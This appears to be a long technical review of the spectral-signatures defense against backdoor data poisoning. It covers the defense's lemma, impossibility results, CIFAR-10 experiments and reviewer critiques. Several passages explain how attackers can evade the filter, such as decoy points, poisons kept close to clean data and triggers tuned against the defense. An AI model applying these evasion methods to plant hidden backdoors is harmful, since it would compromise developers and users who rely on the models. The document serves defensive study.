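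Neither attack meets the condition. The marked cars have less than half the required squared distance and the marked planes have about a quarter, and the corrected constant of 7.1 would widen both gaps. The filter still works on attacks like these, leaving at most four of 500 poisons in any of the paper's attacks on the cat class, so the condition is sufficient for separability but not necessary.

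The same figures show that the argument is too cautious where it relies on Chebyshev's inequality. With the poisons included, the variance of the cat class along v is 1,883.9² / 5,500, or about 645. The clean cats can account for no more than 207 of this. If the marked cars vary no more than the cats do, the gap between the centers must supply the rest. That requires v·Δ to be at least 90% of the length of Δ, so v does point at the poisons. The two centers' distances from the overall mean then differ by at least 4.1 clean standard deviations, and a threshold halfway between them is about 2.1 standard deviations from each center. Chebyshev's inequality allows up to 23% of each group to fall on the wrong side of this threshold, but separability allows only 9.1%. In a bell-shaped distribution, about 2% would fall on the wrong side.

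In 2017, Diakonikolas and colleagues found their earlier filter similarly conservative, as a direct implementation removed no outliers in many realistic cases. They then tuned the removal threshold on data.

The calculation depends on which matrix the published singular values belong to. The caption says the covariance matrix, while the main text says the matrix of centered representations, called M in Algorithm 1. The table above follows the main text. If the caption were right, the largest clean variance for cats would be 1,016.9 itself, the lemma would require a squared distance of about 67,000, and the condition would fail by far more.

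The main text's reading also fits the numbers better. Under the caption's reading, the marked cars would need more than four times the clean cats' variance along v to bring the combined figure up to 1,883.9. The second singular value also supports the main text's reading. With the poisons added, it is 1,030.6 for cats, close to the top singular value of 1,016.9 without them. Adding rows to M would produce this pattern by introducing a new, larger top direction and moving the old one to second place almost unchanged.

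### When the largest variance lies elsewhere

The lemma needs the bound on the spread of both groups, as two changes to the ten-point example show. The first change stretches the clean data sideways by moving the four points at (±1, 0) out to (±4, 0). The poisons remain at (0, 6), six units from the clean center. The horizontal sum of squares is now 64, slightly more than the vertical 61.6, so v becomes horizontal and both poisons score zero. The filter removes three clean points, and the poisoned share rises from 20% to 29%.

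*Spectral signatures* has no protection against this, whereas SPECTRE's rescaling evens out ordinary variation first. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) uses a similar construction to prove that its guarantee requires the rescaling. All the poisons sit at a single point, which lands near the center of the clean data after projection onto the top direction, so filtering can only increase their share. Rescaling by the ordinary covariance also fails. Because the poisons contribute to that covariance, every direction ends up with the same variance, and in high dimensions a direction picked from among them is very unlikely to be the one that separates the poisons from the clean data. The rescaling has to use a covariance estimate that the poisons cannot distort.

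The second change exploits the spread of the poisons. Lai and colleagues point out that an adversary can make the top direction useless by placing two points far out on opposite sides of the mean. If the adversary adds such decoys to the original ten points at (10, 0) and (−10, 0), they cancel in the mean but raise the horizontal sum of squares to 204, against 64 for the vertical. A defender who correctly assumes four poisons then removes the six highest-scoring points, which are the two decoys and the four clean points at (±1, 0). Both poisons at (0, 6) remain and make up a third of the data that is left.

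Discarding extreme points first only partly solves the problem. Lai and colleagues show that a tenth of the corrupted points, placed at a distance ordinary for honest data, can still make the top direction perpendicular to the shift in the mean. Their algorithm therefore keeps the top half of the directions, where most of the shift must lie, and repeats the procedure inside that smaller space. Lemma 3.1 rules out decoys by assuming that the poisons have variance of at most σ² in every direction. Poisons that all carry the same trigger may well satisfy this, but an attacker need not use only such poisons. Placing a decoy is difficult in practice, because the training data are images and the decoy has to be one that the trained network will represent in the right place.

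Ordinary variety inside a class has the same effect as stretching the clean data. The definition of separability allows a clean class to contain subpopulations, but they make the lemma's condition harder to meet. A reviewer of the paper by Tran and colleagues objected that the definition assumes there are none, and gave the example of a class "mammals" that contains bears, dogs and cats. If a class consists of two equal groups whose centers are a distance g apart, the gap alone adds g²/4 to the clean variance. At ε = 1/11, the lemma then requires the poisons to lie about four times as far from the class mean as the two groups lie from each other. Tran and colleagues did test a merged class of cats and dogs, and the filter still worked.

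A small clean subgroup can also be hard to distinguish from poisoned images. Suppose that a share ε of the clean images, say photographs of hairless cats, lies at a distance σ/√ε from the rest. The subgroup adds less than σ² to the class's variance, so the class can still satisfy the lemma's bound, and nothing in the covariance distinguishes these cats from poisoned images at the same distance. The subgroup moves the mean by σ√ε. Diakonikolas and Kane give the same order of magnitude as the limit on how accurately a mean can be estimated when the clean data are known only to have variance at most σ². The factor of 1/ε in the lemma is therefore hard to avoid without assuming more about clean images.

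### What the lemma assumes about training

The lemma takes the representations as given. It shows that the top singular vector reveals two groups if their means are well separated, but it does not model the network, the loss or the trigger, so it does not show that training produces such groups. Tran and colleagues support that claim with experiments and an informal argument that, because the trigger predicts the label, amplifying its signal helps the network predict the label.

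The network does amplify the signal, but that does not determine where the signal ends up. To reduce its training error, the network has to output "cat" for the marked cars. It could do this equally well by keeping their representations apart from those of the cats until the final layer, as the defense needs, or by moving them into the middle of the cats' representations some layers earlier. Which happens may depend on the layer, the attack and the architecture.

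Tran and colleagues nonetheless regard spectral signatures as a barrier for attackers. They think an undetectable attack would require either ruling out that the signatures exist or arguing that training never creates them. But an attacker needs only one set of poisoned examples that works and happens to leave a signature too weak to detect, not a theorem about all of training.

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) describes part of how training responds to a trigger. It analyzes a single artificial neuron that combines a linear response with the square of one learned feature. The data come from two classes, each with a bell-shaped distribution. The attacker shifts a fraction π of one class by a trigger of strength α and gives those examples the other label, so the poisoned share of the target class is ε = π/(1+π), nearly equal to π when π is small.

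As poisons become rarer, the trigger strength needed for a given success rate grows as π^(−1/2) if the feature is frozen, but only as π^(−1/4) if it adapts to the data. With an adaptive feature, cutting the number of poisons by a factor of 100 therefore requires a trigger about three times as strong, rather than ten times. In gradient-descent runs, the learned feature reached between 60% and 95% of the maximum overlap with the trigger.

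These rates matter for the lemma, which compares ‖Δ‖² with σ²/ε. In the raw inputs, the trigger contributes about πα² to ε‖Δ‖². If the model's feature is frozen, the attack keeps working only if πα² stays constant. If the model learns its feature, an attack with a hundredth as many poisons still works with only a tenth of the original πα². A trigger can therefore be strong enough to install a backdoor but too weak for the top singular vector to find in the inputs. This is consistent with Tran and colleagues' failure to detect their triggers in raw pixels, and it means the defense depends on how much the trained representation amplifies the trigger.

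Seddik and Seddik support the idea that training picks out the trigger, but they do not prove the amplification that Lemma 3.1 needs. For their exact results, they set the feature to its best possible alignment with the trigger instead of deriving that alignment from training. These results cover accuracy and attack success, not the covariance of a layer with thousands of neurons.

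## Theoretical arguments that some backdoors cannot be detected

Two later theoretical arguments suggest that some backdoors may escape any detection method. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that a trigger is a feature of the data like any other, so the spectral filter has to rely on an assumption about the data. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove that a company that trains models for others can plant backdoors that no efficient test will find. Their proof concerns an attacker who controls the training itself, so it applies less directly to a filter for training data.

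### Triggers as ordinary features

Methods from robust statistics start with a description of clean data, such as a limit on its variance in every direction, and treat points that do not fit that description as suspect. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that almost no such description exists for photographs. They argue that without one, a detector has no basis for distinguishing a planted pattern from a rare but genuine one.

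To illustrate this, they generated images of hats and pasted them onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, leaving the labels as "cat". Adding a hat to a picture of something else then made the trained model more likely to predict "cat". This is a clean-label attack whose trigger is an everyday object. A cat in a hat is unusual but plausible, so a filter that flags such a picture may be flagging a genuine photograph.

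Their other demonstration uses no poisoned data. A model trained on the unaltered ImageNet learns from the "tennis ball" class to respond so strongly to tennis balls that adding one to a different picture can change its prediction to "tennis ball". They also cite an earlier finding that antlers make CIFAR-10 models more likely to predict "deer".

These examples make it hard to define detection as finding what an attacker planted, but a filter only has to remove the pictures from which the network learns the rule, whoever added them. Removing every cat in a hat would prevent the retrained network from learning the rule from those pictures, though it would also discard a few genuine ones. Tennis balls are a harder case because they are the subject of the class, and removing every picture with a ball would destroy it. The spectral filter would probably not do this, because nearly all the pictures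 contain a ball, so the ball contributes mostly to the class mean, which centering subtracts. But the filter would not stop anyone from exploiting the ball, since there are no planted examples to remove.

Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defense relies on some assumption and can fail when that assumption doesn't hold. Some defenses, for example, assume a small trigger, so a larger one such as a hat evades them. Outlier filters, including spectral signatures, assume that poisoned and clean examples are separable in the model's representation (latent separability). An attacker can defeat these filters by keeping the two groups close together there. The spectral signatures paper states a version of this assumption in Lemma 3.1 but presumes that training will satisfy it.

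In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) prove that universal detection, which uses no knowledge of the adversary, is impossible unless the data can take only very few values. They note that detection may still work in specific scenarios. The spectral filter is designed for one such scenario, in which the poisoned examples share a trigger and the network shifts their representations in a common direction.

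*Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) cites a 2021 result by Manoj and Blum that learning robustly from untrusted data is equivalent to detecting and removing the poisoned examples. Where that equivalence holds, if no filter can remove the poisoned examples, no other way of training on the same data can be robust to them either.

### The strongest-feature assumption

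Since some assumption is unavoidable, Khaddaj and colleagues propose one that they tie to the success of the attack: the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. A feature here is any yes-or-no property of an input, such as having cat ears or a brown pixel. Its strength is the effect that one more training example with the feature has on the model's output for other examples that have it. Let g(k) be the average output on such examples when the training set contains exactly k examples with the feature. The strength is then

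s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k).

The output is the model's score for an example's training label minus its highest score for any other label. For the marked cars, g(0) would be negative, because a network trained without any marked cars labeled "cat" classifies them as automobiles. If the attack works, g(500) is positive.

Khaddaj and colleagues estimate feature strengths by training many models on random halves of the data. If p training examples carry the trigger, each model is trained on about p/2 of them. They assume that, at k = p/2, the trigger is stronger by some fixed amount than every other feature that appears in p examples.

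They justify this by noting that a working backdoor must raise g from a low value at 0 to a high value at p, so g must rise steeply somewhere in between. They also argue that a natural feature stronger than the trigger would itself make a better trigger, and a defense would have no basis for flagging one rather than the other.

This reasoning does not rule out every attack. It guarantees only the average slope, (g(p) − g(0))/p, which shrinks as the attacker adds poisons and need not occur at p/2. An attacker can also succeed with a trigger that isn't the best one available. If some natural feature is stronger, the defense may remove the examples with that feature and leave the backdoor in place.

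The assumption initially failed in one of the eight CIFAR-10 settings that Khaddaj and colleagues tested, which had a very large number of poisons. Models trained on half the data learned the trigger so well that additional poisons made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was essentially zero. When the training examples were ranked by estimated trigger strength, a randomly chosen poison ranked above a randomly chosen clean example only 60.9% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Training on 30% of the data instead raised this to 99.3%. In the other seven settings it was at least 97%. Khaddaj and colleagues could diagnose the problem because they knew which images they had poisoned, but a defender would not have that information.

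Testing the assumption also takes a lot of computation. Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 small networks for each setting, whereas Algorithm 1 of the spectral signatures paper trains two. Each small network took about 40 seconds to train, and all 100,000 took roughly a day with three running at a time on each of 16 graphics processors. For a network that takes a full day to train on one processor, 100,000 runs would take about 274 processor-years.

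Even with all those runs, finding the strongest feature exactly is intractable in general. Khaddaj and colleagues prove that the exact solution identifies the poisons if their assumptions hold, but in practice they use an approximate search. They also ran the 2018 filter in the same settings, where it stopped some attacks and missed others.

### Backdoors planted by whoever trains the model

Goldwasser and colleagues describe a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can slightly change any application so that the model reverses its decision.

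The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the company's model from an honestly trained one. More precisely, for every algorithm A that runs in polynomial time, the difference

| Pr[A(honest model) = 1] − Pr[A(backdoored model) = 1] |

must shrink faster than any fixed power of 1/n as n, a parameter for the size of the problem, grows.

Goldwasser and colleagues show that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a company that trains a model for a bank can hide a backdoor that the bank cannot detect. If the bank can only send inputs to the model and read its answers, the company can do this with any classifier. If the bank can also inspect every weight and the training data, the proof covers two kinds of simple network with one hidden layer of random features. A test that found these backdoors would also solve a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable. Goldwasser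 and colleagues explicitly include the spectral methods of Tran, Hayase and their colleagues among the tests that must fail.

This result bears only indirectly on filtering data, because the attack that survives full inspection leaves the training data untouched. The company runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the algorithm's random numbers, so no filter that ranks training examples can detect the attack. In the threat model of Tran and colleagues, the attacker supplies data and the developer does the training, using random numbers the attacker does not choose. The cryptographic attack could work against that developer only if the attacker had also compromised the software that generates those numbers.

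More recent work extends the result but still assumes that the attacker trains the model. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, cover deep networks that meet certain conditions, including a first layer of fixed random weights. Even unlimited computing power would barely help distinguish their backdoored models from honestly trained ones. The key gives the attacker pairs of different inputs that the model maps to unusually similar outputs. This differs from sending triggered inputs to a target class. Here too, the attacker changes only the randomness of the first layer. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) makes the same distinction between attackers who modify weights directly and those who poison data, whose influence on the model is indirect and can leave separable signatures in its representations.

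An undetectable backdoor may still be removable. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives procedures that query a suspect model on random inputs and combine the answers to cancel any backdoor without looking for it. The procedures require the true labels to follow a fairly simple mathematical rule, such as a nearly linear function. Labels for cat photographs are unlikely to follow such a rule.

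### Attacks that work only through data

Goldwasser and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the spectral defenses suggest data-poisoning strategies "likely fail to be undetectable". They inferred this from the success of those defenses and did not prove it, so their claim adds no independent support for the defenses.

Supporters of spectral signatures can reply that an attacker who only poisons the data must rely on ordinary training to install the backdoor. The network has to learn the attacker's rule from examples, and a rule simple enough to learn that way may not be hard to find. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) makes part of this reply precise. Suppose a training procedure can install a rule for recognizing triggered inputs from m examples labeled according to that rule. The procedure then learns the rule from m examples, and a defender with that many examples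 labeled the same way can run it too. Therefore, no rule can be both easy to install this way and computationally hard to recover.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two rules that each depended on a secret key. When the key was a single position in the input, attack success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together. When the key made the rule as hard to learn as a standard cryptographic problem, neither the attacker nor the defender did better than chance.

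The theorem does not show that a filter will work. It assumes the defender already has a set of inputs sorted into triggered and untriggered, which is what a filter is supposed to produce. Kaneko treats recovering the rule as a separate task from detecting a backdoor. The theorem also requires the training inputs to come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the attacker later uses the backdoor. This excludes poisons optimized against a secret key, and it appears to exclude the stronger clean-label attacks of Turner and colleagues, which alter the training images beyond adding the trigger.

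A trigger can be learnable without showing up along the top singular vector. In the stretched version of the ten-point example, both poisoned points score zero, but a horizontal line at height 3 separates them from the clean points, so even a linear classifier could learn the rule.

Hiding a trigger among the data's ordinary variation may weaken its effect, however. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) finds that, for a class of triggers, a linear model learns the trigger more weakly when the data naturally vary more along the trigger's direction. This result applies to directions in the input, though, and a deep network can rearrange those directions before the layer that the filter examines.

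Clean accuracy is unlikely to reveal poisoning. In the model of Seddik and Seddik, the change in accuracy is at most of order π², where π is the poisoned fraction of the source class, so poisoning a tenth as many examples cuts that bound by a factor of about 100. Granziol and Flynn (2025), in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, find spectral signatures in the input Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how the model's behavior curves as its input changes. They develop the theory for linear regression, report experiments that extend it to deep networks and propose preliminary tests for whether a network has been poisoned. A developer could learn from such a test that a network was poisoned but still not know which examples to remove.

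*RPP* claims to be the first method to detect individual poisoned training examples with a certificate, meaning a mathematical guarantee. Lemma 3.1 cannot serve as a certificate in practice, because checking its condition requires knowing which examples are poisoned.

No theorem discussed here shows that poisons must leave a trace along the top singular vector, or that an attacker can always avoid leaving one. Tran and colleagues claim only that backdoor attacks "tend to" leave a detectable trace. *TraceGuard* (2026), which proposes a newer filter, notes that attackers have repeatedly reduced the differences that such defenses rely on without making their attacks less successful. Whether the trace appears is therefore an empirical question, and it can depend on the trigger, the number of poisons, the layer and what the attacker knows about the filter.

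## The 2018 experiments on small patch triggers

Tran and colleagues reported 70 runs of their defense, all on CIFAR-10 with triggers of only a few pixels. Most runs used a small ResNet, an image classifier built from blocks of layers, where each block adds its output to its input. This ResNet had three groups of five blocks.

Each attack had a source class, a target class, a number of poisons, and a mark with a set shape, color and position. The mark was a single pixel, an X shape or an L shape. The researchers picked four pairs of classes by hand (planes labeled "bird", cars labeled "cat", cats labeled "dog" and horses labeled "deer") and four at random (cars labeled "dog", ships labeled "frog", trucks labeled "bird" and cats labeled "horse"). For each pair, they chose the mark's shape, color and position at random. They also used two triggers they designed themselves, a brown pixel on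 cars and a gray pixel near the bottom right of planes, which could be mistaken for part of a cloud. They ran each attack on the ResNet once with 250 poisons and once with 500, or 5% and 10% of the original target class.

In each run, Tran, Li and Madry trained a network on the poisoned data and tested it on 1,000 images from the source class with the trigger added. The attack success rate is the share of these images that the network gave the target label, so each image changes it by 0.1 percentage points. They then filtered the training data once, retrained the network and repeated the test. They also tested a network trained on clean data on the same images, because it gives some of them the target label by chance.

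The paper does not state which upper bound on the number of poisoned images the filter used. It uses one symbol for both the bound and the true number, so the filter probably used the true number and removed 375 images from the target class in the smaller attacks and 750 in the larger ones.

### Results for single classes

The table shows four of the eight attacks in the paper's main results, at both poison rates. The "before" and "after" columns give the results before and after filtering and retraining.

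| Target class | Poisons added | Attack success before | Poisons left | Attack success after | Rate for a clean-trained network | Clean accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 250 | 99.8% | 0 | 1.0% | 0.8% | 92.60%, 92.57% |
| Horse | 500 | 99.8% | 0 | 1.2% | 0.8% | 92.26%, 92.63% |
| Frog | 250 | 88.8% | 10 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 92.87%, 92.61% |
| Frog | 500 | 93.7% | 3 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 92.82%, 92.74% |
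| Cat (marked cars) | 250 | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 92.45%, 92.24% |
| Cat (marked cars) | 500 | 92.0% | 0 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 92.39%, 92.44% |
| Bird (hardest trigger) | 250 | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% | 92.27%, 92.64% |
| Bird (hardest trigger) | 500 | 89.8% | 7 | 1.5% | 1.2% | 92.32%, 92.68% |

The horse attack was among the easiest to stop. Before filtering, the backdoor worked on nearly every marked image. The filter found every poisoned image, and the retrained network made about as many mistakes on marked images as a network trained on clean data. In the hardest case, the filter missed 57 of 250 poisoned images, but the retrained network labeled only 20 of the 1,000 marked images "bird", compared with 12 for the network trained on clean data.

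In another attack on the cat class, a network trained on clean data already labeled 8% of the marked images "cat". The filter removed every poisoned image, and the retrained network also labeled about 8% of the marked images "cat". These images were probably dogs, because the paper's list of pairs includes cats labeled "dog" but no dogs labeled "cat", while its results include one more attack on the cat class and one fewer on the dog class than the list implies.

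The supplement reports 36 runs, including those in the table, with 18 triggers each tested at both rates. The filter removed every poison in 20 of these runs. It missed 116 of 4,500 poisons (2.6%) in the runs with 250 poisons each, and 19 of 9,000 (0.2%) in the runs with 500 each.

Tran and colleagues claim that filtering brings the attack success rate to within 1% of the clean-trained network's rate. In 35 of the 36 runs, the retrained network's rate was at most one percentage point above the clean-trained network's. In the other run, an attack on the deer class with 250 poisons, the retrained network labeled 2.6% of the marked images "deer", compared with 1.1% for the clean-trained network.

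The filter had left a single poison in that run, and chance differences between training runs could explain the gap. With another bird trigger, the filter removed every poison at both rates, yet one retrained network labeled 2.0% of the marked images "bird" and the other 0.6%. Each figure in the paper comes from one training run, so differences of about a percentage point mean little.

Tran and colleagues also repeated the experiments several times with new random triggers and reported similar results, but only for runs that met their threshold of roughly 90% attack success before filtering. The threshold reasonably excludes runs in which the backdoor was never installed, since these need no defense. But it also excludes weakly learned backdoors, whose poisons the filter was most likely to miss in the published runs.

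### Why the leftover poisons did little

Hayase and colleagues measured how many examples of a trigger a network needs to learn it. They added a one-pixel trigger to truck images labeled "deer" and trained the same type of ResNet on them with no defense.

| Poisons in the training data | Attack success without a defense |
|---|---|
| 500 | 94% |
| 250 | 89% |
| 125 | 63% |
| 62 | 33% |
| 31 | 7.5% |
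| 15 | 0.1% |

Given these figures, it is unsurprising that 10 or 24 leftover poisons had no measurable effect. Success can also drop more abruptly. *Universal Backdoor Attacks* (2023) reports that an ordinary patch trigger on ImageNet was either learned thoroughly or had almost no effect, and that its success jumped when the number of poisons rose to 8,000.

The 57 poisons left in the hardest bird attack are more puzzling, because Hayase and colleagues reached a 33% success rate with about that many. One likely reason is that the bird trigger was harder to learn. With 250 poisons, it worked on 74% of marked images, compared with 89% for the pixel on trucks.

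The 57 were also not a random sample of the 250. They are probably the ones that the first network represents most like real birds, perhaps because the mark barely shows against the background, and a network may learn the trigger poorly from them. The retrained network could also have memorized a few dozen mislabeled pictures without learning a rule that carries over to new images. Tran and colleagues did not test these explanations, though they could have trained a network with 57 randomly chosen poisons in its training set and compared its attack success rate with the 2.0%.

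Poisoned images that the filter misses can still implant a backdoor. When Hayase and colleagues ran the 2018 filter on their own attack with 250 poisoned images, it missed 147 of them, and the retrained network still gave the target label to 88% of images carrying the trigger. Whether an attack succeeds depends on the trigger as well as the number of poisoned images. With a faint wave pattern spread over the whole image, 62 poisoned images were enough for 74% success in an undefended network.

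### Weakly learned backdoors

The bird attack with the most poisons left after filtering was also the one the first network had learned least well, and the other runs show a similar pattern. The first network's attack success rate was below 90% in seven of the 36 runs, and those seven runs contained 120 of the 135 poisons that the filter missed.

The theory would suggest this, because a network that has only partly learned the trigger has probably amplified it less, which makes Δ smaller and brings the two groups' outlier scores closer together. The trigger in the hardest case was probably the gray pixel on planes, which may have been hard to learn because it resembles cloud.

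The relationship is loose, however. Another bird trigger, with 250 poisons, reached only 87.8% success, but the filter missed just one poison. A trigger's success rate on test images evidently does not determine how far apart the training images lie in the layer the filter examines.

For these triggers, the filter finds nearly all the poisoned examples when the network learns the trigger well, and those that remain have little effect when it learns the trigger badly. A dangerous attack would use a trigger that the network can learn from a few poisoned examples while representing them much like clean ones. None of the 2018 ResNet runs produced that combination.

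### Cats and dogs as one class

To see whether a more varied class would hide the poisoned images' signal, Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into one class, "pets". They poisoned this class with car images that carried a trigger and were labeled "pets", using four triggers at two poison rates.

The filter removed every poisoned image in all eight runs. The attacks succeeded on 89.8% to 99.7% of marked cars before filtering, and on at most 0.3% after filtering and retraining. The filter did worse on the unmerged cat class, where it missed 24 of 250 marked cars with one of the triggers.

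The comparison is hard to interpret because Tran and colleagues do not specify how they counted the 5% and 10%. The merged class has 10,000 clean images. If the percentages refer to that total, the attacks added 500 and 1,000 poisoned images, so the filter had twice as many to work with as before. If the attacks still added 250 and 500, the poisoned images made up only 2.4% and 4.8% of the enlarged class, and the result is more impressive.

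Merging cats and dogs is also a mild test of variety within a class, since the two are hard for a network to tell apart. Clean accuracy rose from about 92.7% to about 94.1% after the merge, presumably because confusing a cat with a dog no longer counted as a mistake. The gain equals about 140 of the 10,000 test images, or roughly a fifth of the errors the clean-trained ResNet made on ten classes.

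Merging the labels may make cats and dogs even more alike in the representation, because the network is no longer trained to separate them. A merged class of frogs and trucks would have been a harder test. Tran and colleagues do not report the singular values for the pets class, so there is no direct measure of how much the merger increased its variance.

They also ran the attack in the other direction, with marked cats and dogs labeled "automobile". Here the target class was an ordinary one and the poisons were more varied, which could make them harder to find, because the lemma limits the spread of the poisons as well as that of the clean images. With two of the four triggers, the filter caught everything. With the other two, it missed between one and six poisons, and the number missed again rose as the success of the original attack fell:

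| Attack success before filtering | Poisons left |
|---|---|
| 94.40% | 6 |
| 95.60% | 5 |
| 97.20% | 2 |
| 98.45% | 1 |
| 98.65% to 99.55% (four runs) | 0 |

After retraining, at most 0.25% of marked cats and dogs received the label "automobile". The paper gives no figures for the merged classes from a network trained on clean data, but rates this low make a working backdoor unlikely.

### Results on VGG

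The supplement repeats the 18 single-class attacks on VGG, which stacks its layers without the ResNet's shortcuts. It covers only the attacks with 500 poisons, since 250 were often too few.

The filter removed every poison in 13 of the 18 runs and missed 47 of 9,000 poisons (0.5%) overall. It again did worst against an attack on the bird class, which had an 83.5% success rate before filtering and left 23 poisons afterward. An attack on the cat class left 12, whereas no cat attack with 500 poisons had left more than four on the ResNet.

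These two VGG runs left the most poisons, so their retraining results would best show whether leftover poisons matter. But their printed results after retraining are identical to those for the corresponding ResNet attacks with 250 poisons, which may be a copying error. Both tables list 92.64% clean accuracy and 2.0% attack success for the bird attack, and 92.24% and 0.2% for the cat attack. The next hardest run, on the frog class, left nine poisons, and the retrained network labeled 0.3% of marked images "frog", compared with none for the clean-trained network.

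The VGG results show that the method does not depend on one network design. They provide little evidence about attacks with fewer poisons, because the lower rate was not tested on VGG. It would have been useful to include a VGG attack with 250 poisons that only half succeeded, since weakly learned backdoors were the hard cases on the ResNet.

### The reviewers' objections

Tran and colleagues presented the work as a poster at NeurIPS 2018, a major machine learning conference. The conference published four reviews of the paper, and two of the reviewers found the experiments too limited. One of them still placed the paper "just below the threshold" after reading the authors' reply.

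The reviews concern the submitted version, which differed somewhat from the final paper. One reviewer objected to calling the backdoor a "watermark" because the word has another meaning in security research. A sentence quoted in the review contains "watermark", but the final version of that sentence has "backdoor" instead.

Two reviewers asked for tests on more than one network architecture. The supplement to the final paper provides these with VGG experiments, at least for 500 poisoned examples. One of the reviewers also objected to the use of a single dataset, but all the results in the final paper still come from CIFAR-10, even though its abstract mentions "real image sets".

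The abstract also calls spectral signatures a property of "all known backdoor attacks", which goes well beyond the evidence. The experiments include no larger triggers, such as the traffic-sign stickers of Gu and colleagues or the reading glasses of Chen and colleagues.

The same two reviewers asked about classes that contain distinct groups, a question the pets experiment partly answers. In a comment added after the authors' reply, one reviewer distinguished a class that merely varies a lot from one that falls into separate clusters. Great Danes differ greatly from chihuahuas, the reviewer wrote, but other breeds fill the space between them, so chihuahuas are not really outliers among dogs. It is unclear whether the reviewer had seen the pets results by then. Those results don't settle the matter, because cats and dogs may well overlap in the representation in the same way.

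Another reviewer was interested in the claim that training amplifies the trigger because the network has more capacity than it needs. The reviewer asked whether the separation would persist in a network with fewer filters, or after distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a large one. The final paper tests neither. Comparing a ResNet with a VGG does not answer the question, because they differ in much more than size.

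One objection was that the paper contradicts itself on whether 250 poisoned images are enough to install a backdoor. Tran and colleagues first write that they are, citing the marked planes and cars as examples, but later write that 5% (250 images) was not enough for those two triggers and 10% was. Both statements remain in the final version.

The supplement's results largely resolve the contradiction, because they show that 250 poisons were enough for most of the triggers but not for two of them. With 250 poisons, 12 of the 18 triggers exceeded 90% success on the ResNet and four more reached between 87.8% and 89.8%. The remaining two, one on the bird class and one on the cat class, reached 74.2% and 83.3%. With 500 poisons these two reached 89.8% and 92.0%, so they are probably the ones that the paper uses as illustrations.

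Two reviewers also complained that the paper did not consider how an attacker might get around the defense, and the final version still does not. An attacker who knows the architecture and training algorithm, as the threat model allows, could train a copy of the network, run the filter on many candidate triggers and use the one that left the most poisoned examples in the training set. In the experiments, however, the authors picked triggers at random or because they were inconspicuous.

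Choosing among the 18 published triggers in this way would not have helped the attacker. The bird trigger left the most poisons, and its backdoor did not survive retraining. An attacker could do better by designing the poisoned images. *On Internal Interfaces in Machine Learning Systems* (Hayase, 2026) describes a method that approximates the training process and uses gradients to adjust the poisons. It matches the results of earlier attacks with roughly a tenth as many poisons. A filter that misses a few dozen poisons may not be good enough when they are that effective.

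## Tests that vary the poison rate and the layer

Tran and colleagues tested two poison counts and reported results for one layer. Later experiments with more counts found that their filter fails when the poisons are few and when they make up about half of the class. With few poisons, the top singular vector v doesn't point in the direction that separates poisoned images from clean ones. When poisons make up about half of the class, it does, but clean and poisoned images lie about equally far from the class mean.

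### Too few poisons

The gap Δ between the clean and poisoned centers adds ε(1−ε)‖Δ‖² to the class's variance along Δ. If some ordinary difference among clean images has more variance than that, v aligns with that difference instead.

The published figures for the marked cars give a rough estimate of the poison rate at which the variance from the gap equals the largest natural variance. ‖Δ‖² is about 6,500 and the largest variance among clean cats is about 207, so the two are equal when ε(1−ε) is 207/6,500, or 0.032. That makes ε about 3.3%, which is about 170 poisons beside 5,000 clean images.

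| Poisons beside 5,000 clean images | ε | Variance the gap adds |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 9.1% | 537 |
| 250 | 4.8% | 295 |
| 170 | 3.3% | 207 |
| 125 | 2.4% | 155 |
| 62 | 1.2% | 79 |

The estimate ignores the clean cats' own variation along Δ, which helps the filter by adding to the total in that direction. If they varied half as much along Δ as along their top direction, about 80 poisons would be enough. But the estimate also holds Δ fixed at its value for 500 poisons, while in real training Δ changes with the number of poisons. Training on fewer marked cars rewards the network less for representing the pixel strongly, so Δ probably shrinks and the filter needs more poisons than estimated.

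The crossover also differs between attacks. By the same reasoning, v can reveal 500 poisons only if ‖Δ‖² is at least 12 times the largest clean variance. The minimum ratio rises to 22 for 250 poisons and 42 for 125. For the marked cars, the actual ratio was about 31.

### The sweep over poison counts

Hayase and colleagues tested both the 2018 filter and SPECTRE with between 15 and 500 poisoned images mixed with 5,000 clean images of deer. Each filter removed 1.5 times as many images from the deer class as there were poisoned images. The triggers included a single pixel, a faint wave across the whole image, and patches in the corners of clean-label images made following Turner and colleagues.

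Some attacks also split the poisons into groups. In the three-pixel version, each poison carries one of three pixels, and the attacker puts all three on an image at test time. The table shows how many poisons each filter caught, with the 2018 filter first and SPECTRE second.

| Attack | 500 poisons | 250 | 125 | 62 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 471, 500 | 103, 249 | 0, 122 | 0, 59 |
| Two pixels, split | 172, 495 | 9, 237 | 0, 118 | 0, 59 |
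| Three pixels, split | 147, 486 | 0, 241 | 0, 122 | 0, 57 |
| One wave | 19, 493 | 2, 249 | 0, 123 | 0, 62 |
| Two waves, split | 176, 499 | 10, 248 | 0, 124 | 0, 61 |
| Clean-label, small perturbation (ℓ2) | 500, 500 | 250, 250 | 1, 125 | 0, 62 |
| Clean-label, generative model | 500, 500 | 47, 250 | 28, 125 | 0, 62 |

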